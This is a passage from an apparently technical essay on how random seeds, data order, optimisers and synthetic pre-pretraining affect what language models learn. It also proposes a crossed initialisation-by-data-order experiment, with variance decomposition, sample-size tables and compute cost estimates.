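| Standard well-tuned SGD recipe | 0.0 |

Das and colleagues explain the results by running totals that depend on the learning rate η at each step, the batch size b and the strength λ of the penalty on large weights:

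- Plain SGD: (1/b) × Σ η²
- Penalty on large weights: λ × Σ η
- Adam and similar optimisers: Σ η

The network forgets more when the relevant total is larger. The first total uses the square of the learning rate, so 300 passes at a rate of 0.1 add 600 times as much to it as 5,000 passes at 0.001. This explains why longer training at a low rate had so little effect.

The second commenter had expected path independence to be most likely in simple problems with wide networks and exact gradients. But in Das and colleagues' experiments, the initial scale persisted longest under smooth, unpenalised training, the kind that most resembles exact gradient descent. If the same holds for small networks on toy data, the L1 example came from a setting where the effects of initialisation tend to persist. It would then be weaker evidence about language models, which developers usually train with Adam-type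 optimisers and weight decay.

Adam and weight decay made Kwok and colleagues' copies diverge more, but reduced the effect of a network's starting point in Das and colleagues' experiments. These effects can occur together because training can erase the effect of the initial scale on average accuracy while different seeds still produce networks that make different mistakes. Das and colleagues' measure averages over seeds, so it cannot detect those differences. Their results also cover only image classifiers.

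### Sorting the training text

Developers can also control the data order. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, using the same fixed-length samples from the Pile in one of four orders. One order was random. The other three sorted the samples from low to high by the age at which people typically learn the words, how common the words are, or the variety of verbs. A random shuffle would essentially never produce any of these sorted orders, so comparing runs with different seeds cannot show the effects of sorting.

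To compare how training progressed under each order, Elgaar and Amiri calculated 14 statistics from the weights at each checkpoint and fitted a statistical model that assigned every checkpoint to one of five phases. The smallest models, with 14 million parameters, passed through the same sequence of phases under every order, but the time they spent in each phase varied with the order. For example, sorting by word frequency lengthened the second phase, while the other two sorted orders lengthened the third.

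This extends the earlier evidence that runs learn in a similar order, because here the training text was in a very different order. But five phases based on summary statistics are a coarse description, so two models could pass through all of them and still learn different things.

The sorted orders did affect how stable training was. Elgaar and Amiri measured the gradient noise scale, which compares how much the suggested adjustment to the weights varies between examples with the size of the average adjustment:

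noise scale = total variance of the gradient / (length of the average gradient)²

Random order gave noisier gradients than the sorted orders in models of up to 70 million parameters. Late in training, the loss of some small models trained in random order began to rise again, as their output layers came to rely heavily on a few directions. The sorted orders largely avoided this. Reversing the verb order, so that the samples with the most varied verbs came first, removed that order's late advantage in accuracy. The differences in stability had mostly disappeared by 410 million parameters and remained small at 1 billion, where the researchers compared only the random and verb orders.

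Some differences in specific skills were large. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of grammar question by about 9 percentage points, averaged across model sizes, but didn't help at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, because BLiMP, the grammar test, has dozens of subtests and the researchers trained extra seeds only for the two smallest sizes.

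Sorting text by a property of its words also sorts it by source. Under the frequency order, the models trained on more programming code early, more medical abstracts in the middle and more web pages late. The effects could therefore come from word difficulty or from the subjects the models trained on first or last. Kuditipudi and colleagues showed that models retain text from late in training slightly better, which is another reason to expect the final material to matter.

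Developers already place selected data late in pretraining. OLMo 2's pretraining, for instance, ends with a shorter stage that contains a larger share of high-quality sources. This practice doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the extra copies of those sources also change the overall mix of training data.

### Training on brackets first

A more radical change, called pre-pretraining, is to train the model briefly on an artificial language before any ordinary text. The artificial text can be as simple as sequences of numbers that stand for opening and closing brackets, which the model must learn to match. In 2025, Hu and others reported that, in one run, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 33% less ordinary text. They suggested that nested brackets teach the model something about grammar.

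*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* tested this in models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters. The bracket stage lasted 500 steps, followed by 10,000 steps of ordinary pretraining on 21 billion tokens. The researchers reset the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule between the stages, so the bracket stage could affect later training only through the weights.

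The average score on ten benchmarks rose by at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four text mixtures. Spending the 500 steps on ordinary text instead had almost no effect. A gain of 0.6 is only slightly larger than the half-point spread between the three ordinary seeds, so any one of the smaller gains could be luck, but the overall pattern is harder to explain by luck. The gains also lasted in longer runs.

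| Model and text | Gain after 21 billion tokens | Gain at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, web text | 1.2 points | 1.6 points, after 100 billion tokens |
| 3 billion parameters, mostly web text with some code and maths | 1.1 points | 1.2 points, after 100 billion tokens |
| 7 billion parameters, the same mixture | 0.5 points | 1.0 points, after 75.5 billion tokens |

The results did not support the explanation based on grammar. In the 12 shorter comparisons, only one improvement on BLiMP was larger than the score's fluctuation between checkpoints. In the longest run on web text, the model with the bracket stage was 3 points ahead on BLiMP after 21 billion tokens but 15.5 points behind after 100 billion. The ability to repeat a list of words from earlier in the text improved in all 12 shorter comparisons, and in seven of them the improvement was larger than the fluctuation between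 checkpoints. The researchers conclude that matching brackets teaches a model to find things that appeared earlier in a text.

The benefit at 100 billion tokens is probably more than a remnant of the early weights. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step, so the share of a starting weight that remains is about:

remaining share = exp(−λ × Σ η)

With the published settings for the 3-billion-parameter model, this is about 64% after 21 billion tokens and 11% after 100 billion. The benefit did not shrink in the same way, which suggests that ordinary training preserved or built on what the model had learned in the bracket stage.

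Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, found much less reliable gains in smaller models. They trained on six European languages with four artificial languages and three seeds per setup, and split the text into tokens with either the Llama or the Gemma tokeniser. For each run, they measured how much less text the model needed to match the loss of a model without the artificial stage. The results for the smallest models were:

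| Tokeniser | Gain in all three runs | Mixed | Loss in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 15 setups | 8 | 1 |
| Gemma | 5 setups | 14 | 5 |
| Expected if each run were a coin toss | 3 setups | 18 | 3 |

The Gemma results are close to what chance would produce, while the Llama results are much better. With the Llama tokeniser, one kind of bracket language helped in every run for all six languages. However, several setups share baseline runs, so they are not fully independent, and a baseline that scores poorly by chance makes every comparison with it look good. The Gemma tokeniser also splits numbers into digits, which changes the bracket task.

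The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. The larger models trained on about 32 times as much ordinary text as Riazhskykh and colleagues' models, in batches about 32 times as large, and larger batches reduce the noise in each step. However, the researchers repeated only one of their larger setups with new seeds. That setup gave consistent gains across its three seeds, but Riazhskykh and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that the setups run only once would all do the same if repeated.

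### Early training that gets in the way

Early training can also make later learning worse. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez et al., 2021) reported that pretraining on ordinary text usually helped models learn to write Python code, but when there was plenty of code to learn from, it could leave small models worse than those trained on code from the start. The researchers called this ossification, because the first stage seemed to leave the weights less able to adapt. One reader of Hebbar and Hubinger's post cited the result as evidence of high path dependence.

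*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports a recent case in which a much shorter first stage lowered scores. In one artificial task, the model had to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. After 500 steps of this task and 21 billion tokens of ordinary text, 3-billion-parameter models scored an average of 7.2 points lower than models trained without the extra stage, with drops for all four mixtures of text. The researchers suggest that the task teaches a model to track which numbers have appeared, but not where. The early stage might also have left the weights in a poor state for further training, regardless of what the model learned from it. The researchers did not continue these runs to 100 billion tokens, so the models might have recovered with more training.

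The deficit is about 14 times the spread between the three ordinary seeds at that size. Starting weights drawn in the usual way might hardly affect the average score, but comparing only those seeds would miss the larger effect of weights drawn differently.

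## An experiment that would separate the two views

To measure how much of a model's output depends on accidents of pretraining, researchers would need to vary those accidents, the prompt and the sampling in one experiment. In a crossed design, they would train each of several initialisations on each of several data orders, give every trained model the same prompts, and sample many answers to each prompt. Five initialisations and five data orders would require 25 training runs.

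*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) used a grid like this for fine-tuning, pairing each set of starting weights for the final layer with each order of the training examples. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) used one for pretraining. Yang and Park trained small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and identified each city only by a code. They then fine-tuned the models to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the test mixed the two groups.

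They took ten runs of varying quality and trained every combination of their initialisations and data orders. A run's score did not predict how its initialisation would do with other orders (a correlation of −0.12) or how its order would do with other initialisations (0.02). The best new combination scored 36%, although the two runs it drew on had scored 30% and 25%. A good result seemed to depend on the pairing, so neither the initialisation nor the order from a good run could be reused to get another.

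### Splitting the seed's share

Yang and Park's grid compares one overall score per run. With many prompts, the model term in the earlier division of variance splits into several parts:

score = mean + prompt + initialisation + order + initialisation×order + prompt×initialisation + prompt×order + prompt×initialisation×order + sampling noise

The terms for initialisation, data order and their interaction change a run's average score. The seed-by-prompt interaction consists of the three terms that combine the prompt with initialisation, data order or both.

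The loss figures in *Pre-training under infinite compute* show how to separate such terms. If only the initialisation varies, the variance in final loss comes from the initialisation term and its interaction with order. If only the order varies, it comes from the order term and the same interaction, and if both vary, it comes from all three. Subtracting the squared standard deviations gives shares of about 23% for initialisation, 14% for order and 63% for their interaction. These shares are very uncertain because there are only five models per condition. For example, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of 0.0082 runs from about 0.005 to 0.024. But a large interaction fits Yang and Park's result, and we would expect one if almost any early disturbance changes where a run ends up.

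Rounding differences between graphics processors can disturb a training run. Yang and Park did only one run for each combination of initialisation and data order, so researchers cannot distinguish the effect of rounding from a real interaction between the two. Repeating a few of these runs with both seeds fixed would measure the effect of rounding.

Messing estimates terms like these with a statistical model in which prompts are a random sample from a wider set but language models are fixed, because researchers usually choose them deliberately. Here the runs should also count as a random sample, because the question is about every run that a training recipe could produce.

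### Why the seed-by-prompt interaction matters most

In an invented example, four runs answer four prompts about farming many times each. The table gives the percentage of answers that mention irrigation.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation A, order A | 90 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| Initialisation A, order B | 90 | 70 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
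| Initialisation B, order A | 70 | 90 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| Initialisation B, order B | 70 | 90 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

Every run averages 50% across the prompts, so comparing averages would show no effect of the seed. The prompt accounts for 90% of the variance in the table, and the seed-by-prompt interaction accounts for the other 10%. Yet the answer to every prompt shifts by 20 percentage points with either the initialisation (prompts 1 and 2) or the data order (prompts 3 and 4).

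If the test had included only prompts 1 and 2, the interaction would have accounted for all the variance, even though the runs would not have changed. Researchers should therefore report both the interaction's share of the variance and its size in score points, which is a standard deviation of 10 in both cases.

### Four sets of prompts

Because the shares depend so heavily on the prompts, the experiment needs separate results for different kinds of prompt.

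| Prompts | Prediction if path dependence is low | Prediction if path dependence is high |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Runs agree closely | Runs agree closely on average |
| Rare facts | Runs differ only on facts they met once or a few times | Runs know different facts even after many repetitions |
| Ambiguous prompts | Every run gives a similar mix of answers | Each run favours its own interpretation |
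| Inputs unlike the training data | Runs may differ | Runs differ widely |

For ordinary text, researchers could use held-out passages from the training corpus. They could break down the results by token type and by how hard each token remained to predict at the end of training, as Fehlauer and colleagues did. Large differences between runs with equal losses would count against the forum claim. Close agreement would be only weak evidence against the opposing view, whose supporters expect the runs to differ elsewhere.

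To test rare facts, researchers could plant invented ones in the training text, some once and others 10, 100 or 1,000 times. The forum claim allows for differences on facts that occur only once. It would count against that claim if runs with the same data order but different initialisations knew different facts after 100 repetitions. It would count against the opposing view if all runs knew the same facts after only a few repetitions.

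Each ambiguous prompt should be paired with a clear version. For example, a bare title could be paired with the same title plus a sentence naming the journal and the format. If training runs produce the same mix of news stories and papers even from the bare title, that is evidence against high path dependence. Differences that persist on the clear version are evidence against the forum claim, because the contributor's prediction was about well-specified prompts.

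The last set could include random symbols, one character repeated many times, and artificial patterns with more than one possible continuation. The forum contributor made an exception for such inputs, so disagreement on them would not refute their claim. Agreement would be strong evidence against the opposing view, because the training loss does not require it.

### Choosing the measurements

For the next token, researchers can compare the runs' full probabilities without sampling. Let p̄ be the average of the runs' distributions for a prompt, and let H be the entropy. Then:

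H(p̄) = average of H(p_run) + average of KL(p_run‖p̄)

The first term on the right is the sampling noise within runs, and the second is the difference between runs. For the two runs that gave "he" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the total is 0.611 nats, of which 0.587 is sampling noise and 0.024, or 4%, is the difference between the runs.

A result like this would confirm the forum prediction that sampling matters far more than the choice of run. But sampling noise is a lenient standard, because even a difference of 20 percentage points can look small beside it. Researchers should also compare each run with itself at two checkpoints near the end of training. Kishino and colleagues estimate that the divergence between seeds is about nine times the divergence between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

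To compare whole answers, researchers can sample texts from one run and compute each text's probability under every run. The average difference in log-probability estimates the KL divergence between the runs' answers. Scoring the same texts for format, accuracy and opinion would show whether the divergence is more than a slight difference in word counts. This takes many samples. If a run mentions irrigation in half of its answers, 25 samples estimate that share with a standard error of 10 points, which is too large to reliably detect the differences in the invented example. With 400 samples, the error falls to 2.5 points.

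A run that has learned less could look like one that has learned something different. One check is to compare runs at the checkpoints where each first reaches the same loss. Yang and Park did this with 266 runs, some of which needed 2.9 times as many steps as others to reach the chosen loss. After identical fine-tuning, their scores still ranged from 7.8% to 45.3%, so differences in loss could not explain the spread. Researchers should also compare the final checkpoints, because runs stopped at different steps are at different points in the learning-rate schedule.

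The experiment should also plot every run's score on each skill, using a measure with no pass mark, to check whether the scores form two clusters. Researchers should report results both with and without failed runs, which can inflate the variance. This happened in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* on three of the tasks, where some models did about as well as one that always gives the most common answer.

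### How many runs are enough

A small number of runs gives only a rough estimate of how much runs vary, and it can easily miss an unusual one.

| Independent runs | 95% interval for the standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | If all runs agree, share of possible runs that could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 26% |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 10% |
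| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 3% |

The intervals assume that scores follow a normal distribution. The last column gives the largest share x of all runs that could behave differently, at 95% confidence, when all n observed runs agree. It is found by solving (1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05. For ten runs, x is about 0.26, so even if all ten agree, about a quarter of all runs could behave differently.

Runs in a grid are not fully independent. If the initialisation alone determined whether a run acquired a skill, 25 runs from five initialisations would amount to five tests, and the first row of the table would apply. Researchers could add 25 runs, each with a new initialisation and a new data order. With the five runs on the grid's diagonal, these would make 30 independent runs.

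The average size of the seed-by-prompt interaction is easier to estimate, because each prompt provides another comparison of the same runs. If a run's deviations on different prompts are unrelated, ten runs and 500 prompts give 9 × 499, or 4,491, independent comparisons, enough to estimate the interaction variance to within about 4%. The real precision would be lower, since one missing skill could change the answers to dozens of prompts. Adding prompts also cannot reveal a kind of run that is absent from the sample.

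Messing recommends running a small pilot study to estimate each variance term, then calculating how precise any larger design would be. Messing compared 360 possible designs this way for a safety benchmark. A pilot on existing runs could show whether to spend the money on more runs, more prompts or more samples.

### Early changes and identical fine-tuning

Another group of runs should begin with a deliberate change, because varying only the seed cannot show the effect of such a change. Researchers could penalise large weights for the first 100 steps or move the simplest documents to the start of training. Both options leave the dataset unchanged, but adding a stage of artificial text would alter it.

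A control group should receive random nudges of the same size, because almost any early disturbance may alter a run. If the penalty has a lasting effect, the penalised runs' average answers will differ from the control group's by more than chance would explain. If the effect lasts and ordinary seeds agree closely, then repeating a recipe gives much the same model, but developers could still change the result by intervening early.

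The researchers should also fine-tune every run on identical data, which can expose differences that don't show up before fine-tuning. Yang and Park did this with ten Pythia runs at 160 million parameters and ten at 410 million. They taught the models which city each of 400 invented people lived in and which country each city was in. The training data also included questions about which country 240 of the people lived in, and the test asked the same question about the other 160. Every model scored zero before fine-tuning. Afterwards, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% for the smaller models and from 30% to 54% for the larger ones.

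Those ranges come from one fine-tuning seed per model, so they include some chance variation from fine-tuning. In their experiments with cities, Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen runs ten times each, and the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in the scores. A new experiment should also fine-tune each run several times.

### What existing runs allow

Part of the experiment needs no new pretraining. Besides the ten PolyPythias runs with 160 million parameters, van der Wal and colleagues released three that share the original model's initialisation but not its data order. Researchers could test all of them on the same prompts, replacing the planted facts with real ones that occur rarely in the Pile. The ten runs would give a good estimate of the average seed-by-prompt interaction, and the other three, together with the original, would show how much of that interaction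 can come from data order.

The effect of initialisation is harder to isolate because the three runs released for that purpose all used the same initialisation. This fault may explain why *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* found slightly less variation from initialisation than from data order. Tang and colleagues trained two replacements with different initialisations and retrained the original model in the same software environment for comparison. Even with these models, researchers would only have runs that change either initialisation or order, not both, so they could not estimate how the two interact.

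A laboratory could fill in the rest of the grid by pairing the starting weights from one run with the data order from another. EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, the documentation for one of the runs, links to the shuffled data for all ten seeds and explains how to load each run's starting weights. Five existing runs already form the diagonal of a five-by-five grid, so the laboratory would need only 20 new runs, plus one or two repeats to check that newer hardware and software do not change the results.

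### What larger models would cost

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The estimates below assume a graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $3 an hour. The model sizes and token counts match those of earlier experiments.

| Model | Tokens per run | Processor-hours per run | Cost of 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 300 billion | 200 | $15,000 |
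| 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 540 | $41,000 |
| 3 billion | 100 billion | 1,250 | $94,000 |
| 7 billion | 210 billion | 6,100 | $460,000 |

These are rough figures, and small models usually use the hardware less efficiently. The 3-billion-parameter grid would need 2.5 trillion training tokens, over twice what *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* used for all its experiments at that size. Cost rises with both parameters and tokens, so a grid of 70-billion-parameter models trained on ten times as much text as the 7-billion-parameter models would cost about $46 million.

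### Cheaper substitutes

Researchers could save money by branching, which means training a single model for 90% of its steps and then finishing it ten times with the remaining data in different orders. That would cost as much as 1.9 full runs instead of ten, but it would measure only the effect of the order of the last 10% of the data. In Yang and Park's experiments, scores after fine-tuning from the equal-loss checkpoints had a correlation of 0.84 with scores after fine-tuning from the final ones. Much of the difference between runs was therefore already present before training ended, and branching late would miss it. Branching after 1% of training would capture more of it but save less than 1% of the cost.

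Branches are more useful for showing when differences arise. If researchers start several branches from each of several separately trained models at the same step, the variation between models comes from before that step, and the variation among branches of the same model comes from after it. Repeating this at a few different steps would show how the influence of early random differences grows or fades.

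Another substitute is to replace some of a trained model's layers with random weights and train it further, as Zhao and colleagues did with Qwen. Copies altered this way could differ less or more than separately pretrained runs. Researchers could test the method at 160 million parameters, where ten independent runs already exist. If the altered copies varied as much as the independent runs on all four sets of prompts, researchers would have some reason to trust the method for models too expensive to pretrain repeatedly. A match on ordinary text alone would not be enough, because the runs should agree there under either view.
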